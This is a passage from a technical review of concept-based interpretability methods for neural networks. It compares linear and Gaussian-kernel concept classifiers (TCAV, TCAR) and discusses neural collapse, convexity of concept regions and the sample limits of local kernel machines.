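where the sum runs over all classes j. With only two classes, this equals p₁p₂(α₁ − α₂)·v for class 1, and its sign is the same for every input. The TCAV score can then only be 0 or 1, so it cannot reflect how common a concept is.

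This would explain the heartbeat result. The abnormal heartbeats in the test set consist of 1,608 unknown, 1,448 premature ventricular, 556 supraventricular and 162 fusion beats, and normal heartbeats presumably show none of these. TCAV scores of 1 for all four concepts in the abnormal class and 0 in the normal class would have a correlation of .74 with the true shares, which is the value in the table. So TCAV may have got the direction of all eight effects right and still appeared to do much worse.

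The formula also suggests why TCAV linked yellow wings to American crows, which Crabbé and van der Schaar gave as an example of a false association. When the network assigns "crow" a fairly high probability, most of the remaining probability is probably on similar species. If the "yellow wings" vector happens to line up slightly better with the weights for "crow" than with those for another black bird, the score will be close to 1, although neither bird has any yellow. It is reasonable to criticize TCAV for ignoring the size of an effect, but the same criticism would apply with a curved boundary.

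A high correlation for TCAR does not even require an accurate classifier. Suppose a classifier detects a share t of the inputs that show a concept and wrongly accepts a share u of those that don't. If the true share in a class is q, the TCAR score is

u + (t − u)·q.

This is a straight line in q, so the correlation is perfect for any t greater than u. For example, a classifier with t = 0.6 and u = 0.4 is right only 60% of the time, but it gives scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 to classes with true shares of 0, 0.5 and 1, and these scores correlate perfectly with the shares. The correlation falls when error rates differ between classes or concepts.

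Crabbé and van der Schaar also ran two robustness tests. When they placed the birds on random backgrounds, the correlation fell only from .86 to .82. On MNIST, it fell from .99 to .90 when they altered every image slightly in the way that most changed the network's prediction. These results show that the ranking of classes is stable, though individual classifications may have become less accurate.

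A fair test would compare TCAR with the share of each class on the positive side of the linear boundary, or compare TCAV with the same sensitivity measure computed from local concept directions. The 2022 paper defines this local measure but does not use it in these correlations.

### Comparisons on newer models

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared accuracy more fairly on three image models: CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. They generally used 500 positive and 500 negative examples from the final layer, which gives one representation for the whole image. Their curved classifiers were a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel and TabPFN, a transformer pretrained to classify tabular data. Some linear methods separated the concepts as well as these did, especially the linear support vector machine, so the choice of linear method also matters.

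On some tasks, linear classifiers leave almost no room for improvement. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) used them to look for four kinds of demographic information in six language models. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. When every text contained an explicit clue, such as "he" or "she", the AUC was about 1.0, the maximum.

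Hai and Li's theory describes when a curved boundary could help. If the positive and negative representations form two bell-shaped clusters with the same spread, no classifier can beat the best linear one. If the representations lie on a strongly curved surface, there is a limit to the AUC a linear classifier can reach. They confirmed with kernel classifiers and small neural networks that this limit applies only to linear classifiers.

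No boundary can recover information missing from the input. If only a fraction *a* of the texts contains any demographic clue, the AUC in their model cannot exceed 1 − (1 − *a*)²/2, however far apart the clusters are. With clues in 30% of texts, the limit is about 0.76 for both flat and curved boundaries.

Most other comparisons on language models use a multilayer perceptron (MLP) instead of an RBF classifier. An MLP is a small neural network that can draw curved boundaries but does not rely on distances between examples. These studies therefore test whether concepts are linear, but provide less evidence about whether they are smooth. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compared linear and MLP probes on data about students' misconceptions. On one data set, the MLP did worse than the linear probe in 11 of 12 cases. On a second, with 15,384 examples, it did better in all 12, but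 by at most 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*PoolBench* (2026) found that in three mid-sized language models, the concepts that were hard for a linear probe stayed close to chance with an MLP. It therefore reports no sign that these concepts were present in a form that only a curved boundary could find. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) found that nonlinear probes could be more accurate but led to the same conclusions about which models and layers contained the information.

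The clearest gains for a Gaussian kernel are in audio. In *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026) predicted properties of recordings from the 512-dimensional representations of CLAP, a model trained on pairs of audio and text. They compared a linear probe with kernel ridge regression, which adds up Gaussian similarities as an RBF classifier does but predicts a quantity instead of a yes-or-no label. The table gives the range of R² over five data sets, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

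| Property | Linear probe | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Reverberation time | 0.67 to 0.95 | 0.75 to 0.99 |
| Loudness | 0.76 to 0.99 | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| Average frequency, in semitones | 0.36 to 0.97 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Average frequency, in hertz | below −1 to 0.43 | 0.60 to 1.00 |

The last two rows measure the same property of the sound, since the number of semitones is 12 log₂(f/440), where f is the frequency in hertz. Changing only the scale turned a linear probe that had mostly failed into a useful one. How the user defines the concept can matter as much as the type of classifier, as with the black and white stones in Othello.

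The linear probe seems to have failed in hertz at least partly because it was poorly trained, though Martel and colleagues concluded from the failure that the frequency lies on a curved surface in the representation space. A linear probe can get an R² of 0 on its training data by predicting the average for every clip, so the best linear fit cannot score below 0 there. The probe had only 513 coefficients to fit on about 80,000 training clips of white noise, so the best fit should score nearly the same on new clips. An R² below −1 means that training stopped far from the best fit. A likely cause is that the target values ran into the thousands, while each step of the optimizer changed a coefficient by only about 0.001.

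The semitone figures are a better test. The kernel improved R² on all five data sets, by 0.03 for white noise and by 0.34 for a collection of 150 songs. However, the kernel probe used up to 10,000 labelled examples, and concept classifiers rarely have that many. The 2022 experiments used 400.

A kernel method may also be useful for reasons other than accuracy. Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, replaced the single classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers. Their method works with very few examples and distinguishes uncertainty in the probe from fuzziness of the concept in the model's representations. Concept density is close to zero in both cases, so it cannot tell them apart.

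### How much do the results vary between samples?

Drawing new random negatives can change both the classifier and the conclusion of a concept analysis. Wenkmann and Garreau give the example of a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, where 0.5 means no consistent effect. They found that the concept vector becomes more stable as the number of negatives N grows, but the TCAV score often does not. The score depends only on whether each input's sensitivity is positive, so a tiny change in the concept vector can flip the sign of a sensitivity close to zero, however large N is. They recommend averaging the score over several runs with fresh negatives, since averaging s runs divides the variance by s.

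For kernel classifiers, they proved that the variance of the weight vector w is at most 2/(λ²N) with a Gaussian kernel, where λ is the strength of the penalty on the norm of w. Replacing one negative example with another moves w by at most 2/(λN), because each negative has a weight of 1/N in the training objective and the penalty limits how far w can move. A general inequality for independent samples then bounds the variance by half the sum of the N squared movements. The classifier's output at any point varies no more than w does. The theorem covers classifiers that have no bias term and give the positive and negative sets equal total weight.

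Wenkmann and Garreau also measured how much both scores varied on ResNet-50, using concepts such as "striped" and "dotted", and fitted curves to the results. The table converts their curves for one middle layer into standard deviations. The linear classifier here is logistic regression.

| Random negatives | TCAR score | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 300 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

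The TCAV score is more stable than the TCAR score with fewer than about 110 negatives, but less stable with more, because its variance levels off while that of the TCAR score keeps falling. The difference was much larger for a network that predicts people's incomes. For the concept "female" at that network's first layer, with 200 negatives, the fitted curves give a standard deviation of 0.02 for TCAR and 0.27 for TCAV with a linear support vector machine.

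Concept smoothness may explain why TCAR is stable. The score changes only when inputs cross the border of the concept activation region, and if that border runs through nearly empty space, few inputs are close enough to cross it. The drawback of the kernel classifier is its computing time. Wenkmann and Garreau found that this grows with the square of N, but only in proportion to N for the linear classifiers.

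## Why would a trained network make concepts smooth?

Training objectives usually contain no term for concept smoothness, so smoothness usually arises as a by-product. Classification training pulls inputs of the same class together. Self-supervised training, which needs no human labels, often pulls together inputs that are variations of one another. A network that changes the distances between inputs only moderately also keeps any smoothness they already had. These explanations apply to different concepts, and they partly conflict, because pulling a class together removes the distances between its members.

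### Classification and neural collapse

Training often continues after a network classifies every training image correctly. The loss is still above zero at that point, because softmax never gives a class a probability of exactly 1. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured what happens to the last hidden layer during this phase. They trained 480 networks, covering three families of image network and seven standard data sets, and found four changes that occur together:

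- The representations of each class shrink towards their mean.
- The class means become equally far from their overall average and equally far from one another.
- The output layer's weight vectors line up with the class means.
- The predicted class becomes the one with the nearest mean.

This pattern is called neural collapse. In a fully collapsed layer, any concept that depends only on the class is smooth. If the class means are a distance D apart, an input that has the concept and an input that doesn't are also D apart, no matter which classes have the concept.

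Full collapse would also make every such concept linearly separable, so it is a weak argument for RBF classifiers. A hyperplane can separate any subset of C equidistant class means from the rest, but the means can only be equidistant in a space with at least C − 1 dimensions. The square of striped animals has four classes in only two dimensions, so it is not a collapsed arrangement. The last hidden layer of the 2022 MNIST network also had too few dimensions for its ten digits, so an RBF classifier could keep an advantage there.

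Collapse on the training images does not guarantee anything about new ones. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, point out that the usual theory of collapse leaves out the images. It treats each training image's representation as a free variable that training can set, and under a variety of assumptions the best solution is collapsed. They cite an experiment with random labels as further evidence that collapse can occur whatever the images are. A class whose members were chosen at random could therefore be perfectly smooth on the training set but not at all smooth on new images.

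In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the training images collapsed but the test images did not. They argue that full collapse onto the correct class means is infeasible for test images. Their definition requires it to occur with training sets of any size, so a network trained on ten examples would have to contain the best possible classifier.

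Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, had concluded the opposite, that collapse extends to new images and even to new classes. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Hui and colleagues call it collapse only if the spread within each class vanishes as training continues on a fixed set of images. They also found that larger training sets bring the test images closer to collapse. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* takes the sceptical view that inspection of real networks does not support collapse to a single point per class.

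Smoothness requires much less than complete collapse. Hui and colleagues measure collapse as the spread within classes divided by the spread between class means, both as average squared distances, so 0 is complete collapse. If this ratio is 0.1 for ten classes whose means are D apart, two images of the same class are typically 0.3D apart and two images of different classes about 1.04D apart. The classes are then far from collapsed, but nearly all of an image's closest neighbours would belong to its own class.

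It matters whether concept examples come from training or test images. Crabbé and van der Schaar drew theirs from the network's training data. If the network has partly collapsed those images, they will form tighter clusters than new inputs do, and a concept will look smoother than it is.

### Concepts that vary within a class

A fully collapsed layer contains no information except the class. The heartbeat network had only two classes, normal and abnormal, so full collapse would have put all four kinds of abnormal heartbeat at a single point, where no classifier could tell them apart.

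Real networks seem to keep distinctions that their training labels leave out. Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship, and trained a ResNet-18 on the pairs. The representations collapsed into five clusters, as the theory predicts, but each cluster consisted of two smaller ones that matched the original classes and remained after 1,000 passes through the data. They then used a clustering algorithm to split each of the five clusters in two and trained a linear classifier on the resulting labels. It classified more than 93% of the test images correctly into the original ten classes, about as many as a network trained on all ten labels.

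"Airplane" is therefore still smooth in this layer, but only at a small scale. Suppose the five clusters are 10 units apart and the two halves of each cluster are 0.5 apart. With equally many examples per cluster, the coordinate variances sum to about 40, so scikit-learn's default γ is 1/40 after centring. An airplane then has a similarity of 0.994 to a dog, compared with 1 to an identical airplane. To separate them, the user would need a much smaller bandwidth, or negatives that come only from the same cluster.

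Airplanes and dogs are also an easy case, because they look so different. Yang and colleagues found that image structure shapes the representations early in training and the labels matter more later. When they split each class at random into two, the representations first formed ten clusters and only later twenty. A subtle difference within a class, such as a bird's posture, creates less early structure for training to preserve. Hui and colleagues found settings where more collapse made the last layer less useful for a new task, which suggests that some information disappears or at least becomes hard to use.

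An earlier layer may be a better place to look for such concepts, though not necessarily the one just before the last. Hui and colleagues found preliminary signs of collapse in earlier layers too. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) also describes collapse across the final layers. It adds a term to the training objective that forces each class to keep some internal variation, which is only useful if the network can still be trained.

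### Self-supervised training

Many networks learn mainly from unlabelled data. For example, when trained on images, the model data2vec learns to produce the same representation for an image and for a copy with parts masked out. This pulls related inputs together without using class labels. A photograph of a tiger with one corner masked still shows stripes, so "striped" applies to both neighbours.

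Which concepts become smoother depends on the variations used in training. If the copies also had random colours, a blue car and its orange copy would have to share a representation, and "orange" could not be smooth. The pairs also connect only versions of the same image, so two different tigers end up close together only if the effect spreads through intermediate cases, for instance if the unmasked part of one tiger looks much like the unmasked part of another. This seems plausible for texture, but it isn't guaranteed for concepts in general.

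Self-supervised models contain a good deal of class structure before they are trained on any labels. *On convex conceptual regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) compares training a single linear layer on top of several frozen models with fine-tuning, in which training on the labels also changes the network itself. With data2vec, the linear layer classified 47% of images correctly into 1,000 classes, against 84% after fine-tuning. For eight types of blood cell the figures were 85% and 94%, and for spoken digits 64% and 99.9%. The linear-layer accuracies show how linearly separable the classes already were, but they don't measure smoothness.

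Clustering provides more direct evidence. Tětková and colleagues grouped 5,000 images in 24 ways, using only the distances between data2vec representations, and compared each grouping with the human-made classes. The groupings that matched the human classes better also had better-connected clusters (r = .91, by the graph score described below). However, the groupings contained 10, 50 or 100 clusters, and the number of clusters could have affected both measures.

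Language models learn by predicting the next word, which gives a stronger argument for smoothness in their last layer. A French text and an English text make different next words likely, so their representations must produce different scores for many words. The representations therefore cannot be close under a distance based on the model's outputs, so the concept "is in French" is smooth under that distance. The argument applies to any concept that strongly affects the next word. It does not apply to earlier layers or to the raw distance between representations.

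### Smoothness inherited from the input

A network may also simply preserve smoothness that was already there. Suppose the map g from inputs to representations changes every distance by a factor between c and K:

c · (distance between x and x′) ≤ distance between g(x) and g(x′) ≤ K · (distance between x and x′).

Such a map is called bi-Lipschitz. The upper limit is the ordinary Lipschitz condition, and it keeps the representations of nearby inputs close together. The lower limit stops g from mapping different inputs to the same point. If inputs with opposite labels are at least m apart, their representations are at least c·m apart, so the concept stays smooth at any distance below c·m.

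Both limits matter, because smoothness is useful only at a scale where representations have neighbours. Suppose that inputs with opposite labels are at least 10 apart and that every input has a neighbour with the same label within 2. If c is 0.5 and K is 2, representations with opposite labels are at least 5 apart and every representation has a neighbour with the same label within 4, so the nearest neighbour always has the right label. If c is only 0.1, representations with opposite labels may be as little as 1 apart, so the nearest neighbour may have the wrong label.

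The lower limit fails when clearly different inputs get nearly the same representation. Researchers who study how uncertain a network should be about its predictions call this feature collapse. Unlike in neural collapse, the inputs need not belong to the same class. For example, the representation of an unfamiliar object may fall among those of familiar objects, and the network will then classify the object with confidence.

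Some networks can satisfy both limits by design. In a residual network, each block adds a correction r(x) to its input x. If r(x) changes by at most L times the change in x, and L is less than 1, the block multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − L and 1 + L. Ten blocks with L = 0.1 keep the overall factor between 0.35 and 2.6. With L = 0.5, the range is 0.001 to 58, too wide to be of much use. Ordinary networks have no such guarantee, because standard training does not keep L small and a ReLU unit merges all inputs for which it outputs zero.

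The main weakness of this explanation is that few interesting concepts are smooth in the input. Overall brightness is smooth in an image's pixels, but "striped" is not, since a striped and an unstriped animal against the same background may be closer in pixel space than two photographs of tigers. The argument is probably more useful between layers. If a concept is smooth at one layer and the next few layers change distances only moderately, it will still be smooth after them.

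Preserving the differences between individual tigers also conflicts with neural collapse, which drives c towards zero within each class and so would merge all tigers. The paired classes of Yang and colleagues show a compromise, in which the distances within a class shrink a great deal but keep their pattern.

### Are concept regions convex?

The broadest set of measurements concerns a related property, convexity. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts are convex regions in the spaces people use to compare things, so that anything between two examples of a concept is also an example. *Spaces in the Brain* (Balkenius and Gärdenfors, 2016) gives colours, tastes and vowels as cases where this holds well. One of the main arguments for the proposal is that convex concepts are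 easier to learn, because a learner who has seen two examples can infer that everything between them belongs to the concept too.

Tětková and colleagues tested whether networks have the same property, in a study that appeared in *Nature Communications* in July 2025. They used two scores:

- **Euclidean convexity:** take two representations with the same predicted class, place points at equal intervals along the line between them, and find the share of those points that the network assigns to the same class.
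- **Graph convexity:** link each representation to its 10 nearest neighbours, find the shortest path through the links between two members of a class, and find the share of the intermediate points that belong to the class. The score is 1 if the two are directly linked and 0 if no path connects them.

The graph score is meant for data that lie on a curved surface, where a straight line would leave the surface. It is also more informative about smoothness, because it depends on whether neighbours belong to the same class.

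They applied both scores to self-supervised models in five domains. They also scored randomly assigned labels as a baseline for a meaningless concept. The table gives this baseline from the 2023 preprint and, from the published study, the share of variation in recall after fine-tuning that the graph score explained. Recall is the share of a class's examples that the model recognises.

| Domain | Classes | Graph score for random labels | Variation in recall explained |
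|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 0.1% | 7% |
| Movement recorded at the wrist | 4 | 25% | 69% |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 9% | 1% |
| Text | 20 | 5% | 12% |
| Blood cells | 8 | 13% | 18% |

The real classes scored well above these baselines, and fine-tuning raised their convexity in every domain. For blood cells, the graph score in the last layer rose from 78% before fine-tuning to 99% after it.

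The link between convexity and later performance is much weaker. *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), a news article from the researchers' university, presents convexity before fine-tuning as a predictor of how well a model will learn a class. Across the 1,000 image classes, the correlation was 0.265, and the preprint had reported 0.22 and 0.24. Convexity did better than the three estimates of dimensionality Tětková and colleagues tried, none of which correlated with accuracy above 0.09, but it leaves 93% of the variation unexplained. The 69% for movement comes from only four classes. Pooling all the domains gives 27%, but data sets with fewer classes have higher scores to start with, so part of that may reflect differences between data sets.

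A concept can be smooth without being convex. The striped discs around the tiger and the zebra are smooth at any distance below 1.4, but a straight line from one disc to the other passes outside both. The graph score would be about 50%, because two striped animals are connected only if they come from the same disc. The preprint notes that the overlap of two convex regions is always convex but their union may not be, and "striped" is the union of tiger and zebra. So a low convexity score is not evidence against smoothness when a concept covers several kinds of thing.

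In this respect convexity is the stronger condition, but it does not imply smoothness. The region of "large" birds is convex and would get a perfect Euclidean score, even though many birds lie close to its border. Its graph score would be lower, because the shortest path between two large birds near the border could pass through a slightly smaller bird outside the region.

In the preprint, Tětková and colleagues also tried linking all representations closer than a fixed distance, instead of linking each one to its 10 nearest neighbours. The graph split into many disconnected pieces, although it had about the same number of links. Some parts of the space are evidently much more crowded than others, so no single distance gives every point a suitable set of neighbours. An RBF classifier that uses a Gaussian kernel with one bandwidth has the same problem.

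The study is limited as evidence for concept smoothness mainly because it used the models' own predictions as labels. This guarantees perfect Euclidean convexity in the last layer. Each class score is a linear function of the last layer's representation, so at the midpoint between two representations, each score is the average of its values at the two ends. If "tiger" has the highest score at both ends, it also has the highest score at the midpoint. The same would be true of a network with random weights. With human labels, the last layer's regions are convex only to the extent that the network classifies correctly.

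The same guarantee doesn't hold for predictions in earlier layers, so the rise of both scores with depth is a real finding. But it concerns classes the network computes from its own representations, not labels that people supply, such as "striped". Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, found that convexity in image models correlates with how well the models match human behavioural data. This makes it a little more likely that human concepts also form orderly regions.

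### How smoothness changes with depth

The preprint also includes a test with human labels, which is more relevant to concepts. In data2vec, Tětková and colleagues compared 56 object classes with 56 other concepts (47 textures and 9 colours), using 50 images of each. The graph score depends on nearest neighbours, so it gives some idea of how neighbour agreement changes from layer to layer. The score for object classes rose throughout the network, while the score for textures and colours rose in the first half and fell in the second.

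This fits the explanations above. Early layers make all kinds of visual similarity easier to find, and later layers keep the kinds that matter for the training task while weakening others. Plots of the representations suggested that colours cluster mostly at the input and textures towards the end, but the scores do not quite agree. Textures made up 47 of the 56 concepts, so the average score should hardly have fallen in the second half if textures were becoming more clustered there. The scores are probably more reliable, because the plots show only some of the concepts, reduced to two dimensions.

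Fine-tuning can raise or lower smoothness, depending on the concept. When Tětková and colleagues fine-tuned an audio model to recognise spoken digits, the graph score rose for phonemes, the individual sounds that make up words, and fell for speaker identity. Telling "five" from "nine" requires distinguishing the sounds, but not the speakers. In the image model, fine-tuning on object classes raised the average score for textures and colours as well, presumably because they help to identify objects.

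The effect of depth varies between models. In the language model RoBERTa before fine-tuning, the graph score for 20 discussion topics stayed roughly constant across the layers, while the Euclidean score rose sharply in the second half. Tětková and colleagues suggest that some topics consisted of several disconnected pieces. An RBF classifier can still work for such topics as long as each piece contains some labelled examples.

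### Regions and directions in language models

For language models, the most detailed evidence that nearby representations share a meaning comes from Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*. They described the representation space as a collection of overlapping regions, each with a centre and ten directions in which it mainly varies. A representation in region k is approximately

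h ≈ μ_k + W_k z,

where μ_k is the centre, the columns of W_k are the ten directions, and z contains ten numbers that give the position within the region. The regions are Gaussian bumps, like those of an RBF classifier, except that each bump has its own shape and the method finds the bumps without concept labels. The statistical name for this model is a mixture of factor analysers (MFA). Shafran and colleagues fitted versions with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to 100 million representations from each of several layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, two fairly small models from 2024.

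Most of the sampled regions had a recognisable theme, ranging from broad ones, such as film genres or emotions, to narrow ones, such as the word "National" in different contexts. In Gemma, regions tended to follow particular words, while in Llama they followed meaning more often. Texts about one topic use many different words, so the same concept can be smooth in one model and scattered in the other.

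Shafran and colleagues also checked whether neighbouring regions are related. For each of 670 regions, they found the three with the closest centres and had a language model judge how many shared the region's theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, at least two in 36% and all three in 20%. These sum to an average of 1.17 out of 3, so about 39% of neighbouring regions shared the theme. This is probably far more than for random pairs among thousands of regions, though the comparison would be worth making. Meaning seems to be fairly consistent within a region and much less so between neighbouring regions, so an RBF classifier's bandwidth should not be much larger than a region.

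Shafran and colleagues evaluated the method on a benchmark that tests whether one can find where a model represents a particular fact, such as which continent a place is on, and change the model's output by editing the representation there. The last task involves the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The table compares the regions with two methods based on directions. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) describe each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary that they learn without labels. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses labels to find the directions that best control one chosen fact.

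| Model and task | SAE | Regions (MFA) | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

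The regions did better than the dictionary of directions on all eight tasks, but DAS, a linear method, was best on six. DAS had the advantage of learning directions for each task from labels, while the region method used labels only to select which of its centres and directions to edit.

Using only the centres in Gemma made almost no difference for continent, language and country, but it lowered the multiple-choice score from 80 to 39. The region a representation is in thus seems to carry most of the available information about geography, while the position of the right answer depends on where the representation lies within its region. A classifier that relies on distance is well suited to the geographic information, but the answer's position may move the representation too little to be noticeable next to the distances between regions.

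Feature manifolds, which are curves or surfaces along which a property varies, are further evidence for local structure. Shafran and colleagues cite work showing that a language model's representations extend in many directions overall but vary in only a few around any given point. A simple example is the circle formed by the days of the week. A straight line can cut off any run of consecutive days, such as the weekend, but it cannot separate Tuesday and Thursday from the rest. An RBF classifier with a short bandwidth can do both, provided each day forms a tight cluster. Many named concepts are runs of this kind, so a linear classifier does not necessarily fail when the manifold is curved.

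Evidence for regions is also compatible with the many properties researchers have found along single directions. Suppose a model has a separate region for each of 8,000 topics, and positive sentiment shifts a representation by the same small amount in every region. Sentiment is then linear even though topics form regions. 400 labelled examples cover at most 5% of the regions, so for most new texts, every labelled example is in a different region. An RBF classifier with a short bandwidth then has no relevant neighbours to compare with, but a linear classifier can learn the direction from the topics it has seen and apply it to the rest. The RBF classifier could also learn the direction if its bandwidth were long enough to span many regions, but it would then be nearly linear.

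## When does the assumption fail?

Concept smoothness fails if the label changes so often across the space that nearby examples predict it poorly, or if differences unrelated to the concept make up nearly all of the distance between representations. In the second case, an RBF classifier may still be fairly accurate because its boundary becomes almost flat in a space with many dimensions. Its accuracy is then evidence that the concept is linear, not that it is smooth.

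### Labels that change too often

Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005), in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Local Kernel Machines*, studied the limits of classifiers that rely on nearby examples. Suppose a classifier's output is the sum of k Gaussian bumps of equal width and a constant bias, as in a support vector classifier with one bump per support vector. The output can then change sign at most 2k times along any straight line through the space.

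The proof reduces the problem to one dimension. Let t be the position along the line, tᵢ the point on the line closest to example i, and rᵢ the distance from the example to the line. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the point at t to the example is (t − tᵢ)² + rᵢ², so its similarity to the example is

exp(−γrᵢ²) · exp(−γ(t − tᵢ)²).

The first factor does not depend on t, so the output along the line is a sum of at most k one-dimensional Gaussians plus the bias. Schmitt published the bound for this case in 2002.

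The one-dimensional bound follows from counting the zeros of the output's derivative. Differentiating removes the bias, and multiplying by exp(γt²), which is never zero, turns each Gaussian's contribution into a linear function of t times an exponential. A sum of k such terms has at most 2k − 1 zeros, for much the same reason that a polynomial with 2k coefficients has at most 2k − 1 real roots. The derivative must be zero somewhere between any two zeros of the output, so the output has at most 2k zeros.

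If a layer records the exact number of stripes along one direction, from 1 to 1,000, the concept "odd number of stripes" switches between true and false 999 times along that line. A Gaussian classifier then needs at least 500 support vectors to classify every count correctly, so 400 training examples are too few at any bandwidth.

The bound applies only to a boundary that follows every change of class. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a wavy boundary that a straight line crosses 19 times. Learning that boundary takes at least 10 Gaussians. But if few inputs lie among the waves, a straight boundary made from two Gaussians may be almost as accurate.

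### Parity

Bengio and colleagues' other main example, the parity function, does not depend on lines. Each input has d yes-or-no properties, coded as 1 and 0, and the concept is present if an even number of them are 1. The square of striped animals is the case d = 2, because the tiger and the zebra are at the corners where the two coordinates agree. They proved that a classifier made of Gaussians centred on the data points needs at least 2^(d−1) Gaussians to get parity right at every corner. That minimum is 2 for the square, 512 for ten properties and 524,288 for twenty.

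They first show that, without a bias, every corner needs a non-zero weight, positive where the concept is present and negative where it is absent. Adding a bias has the same effect at the corners as adding a fixed amount to every weight, because each corner has the same total similarity to all the corners. If a positive corner and a negative corner both started with zero weight, this addition would give them the same weight, but one weight must be positive and the other negative. The corners with zero weight must therefore all have the same label, so at least half of the 2^d corners have non-zero weights.

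Freely placed Gaussians could solve the problem with only d + 1 centres, along the diagonal of the cube. A support vector classifier cannot place its centres there, because they are always training examples. When Bengio and colleagues trained one on 4,000 of the 32,768 corners for fifteen properties, it misclassified 90% of 20,000 other corners. Most test corners differed from a training corner in just one property, and changing one property always reverses the label.

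Parity is nevertheless smooth at any distance below 1, the distance between adjacent corners. A network could map each combination of properties to its own tight cluster, which would perfectly satisfy the majority and agreement requirements of Assumption 2.1. The classifier would still fail because there are more clusters than examples, so the user has too little data to benefit from the smoothness.

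### How many examples does each cluster need?

With 200 positives spread evenly over 50 clusters, each cluster gets four. Four are enough to label a tight cluster in which every input has the concept, but too few to locate the concept's border if it runs through a cluster. If the user draws the positives at random from equally common clusters, each cluster has a 1.8% chance of getting none, so on average about one of the 50 is missing. Rare clusters are much more likely to be missing. A cluster that contains 0.5% of the positive inputs has a 37% chance of getting none, and one that contains 0.1% has an 82% chance.

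Examples in other clusters don't help the classifier label a cluster that has no examples of its own. If those examples are many bandwidths away, their similarities to points in the cluster are all close to zero, so the bias determines the label and the whole cluster gets the same one. If the bias is zero, the nearest example determines the label, and that example may well be negative.

Unlabelled data does not remove this limit. In *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux prove that methods that link each input to its nearest neighbours and spread labels along the links cannot produce more separate regions of constant label than there are labelled examples. A concept that alternates across five bands in each of four independent directions has 5⁴ = 625 regions, so 400 labelled examples are too few.

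The main reply to this objection is that difficulty depends on how many times the concept varies over the data, which Bengio and colleagues call its "apparent complexity", and not on the number of coordinates in itself. A concept that depends on two wide clusters is easy to learn in any number of dimensions if the clusters are far enough apart.

The dimension that matters is also the dimension of the surface the data lie on. For a wide class of kernel methods, if n examples give a certain error in one dimension, reaching the same error in d dimensions takes on the order of n^((4+d)/5) examples. If 100 examples are enough in one dimension, about 10,000 are needed in six and a million in eleven. *How isotropic kernels perform on simple invariants* (Paccolat, Spigler and Wyart, 2020) cites estimates of about 15 dimensions for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, and about 35 for CIFAR-10, which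 has 3,072 numbers per image.

Fifteen dimensions would still be too many if the concept varied freely along all of them. However, the error of distance-based kernels falls faster with more data than the dimension alone would suggest. On MNIST, the error falls roughly as the number of examples to the power −0.4, where the dimension would suggest a power near −1/15. On CIFAR-10, the power is about −0.1, where the dimension would suggest one near −1/35. Ten times the data therefore divides the error by about 2.5 on MNIST but only 1.3 on CIFAR-10. Since both rates are better than the dimension would suggest, the labels must have some simpler structure. These figures are for raw images and object classes, so they are only a rough guide to concepts in a trained network's layers.

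### Unrelated variation can hide a concept

A concept can also fail to be smooth even when its label changes only once. For example, one coordinate of the representation might be 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, while 1,000 others are unrelated to the concept and follow independent standard normal distributions. A linear rule that uses only the concept coordinate is always right, despite this nuisance variation.

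Each nuisance coordinate adds 2 on average to the squared distance between two inputs, because the difference between two independent standard normal numbers has variance 2. The 1,000 nuisance coordinates together add 2,000. If the inputs have different labels, the concept adds another 2² = 4, for an average of 2,004. The standard deviation of the squared distance is √8,000, or about 89, in both cases, so the concept's contribution is small compared with the random variation.

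For a new input, a randomly chosen example with the same label is closer than one with the opposite label only about 51.5% of the time. The nearest of 200 positive and 200 negative examples has the same label as the input about 54% of the time. A million examples would raise this only to about 57%. By contrast, ordinary least squares would recover the perfect linear rule from 1,002 examples, because it has 1,001 weights and a constant to determine.

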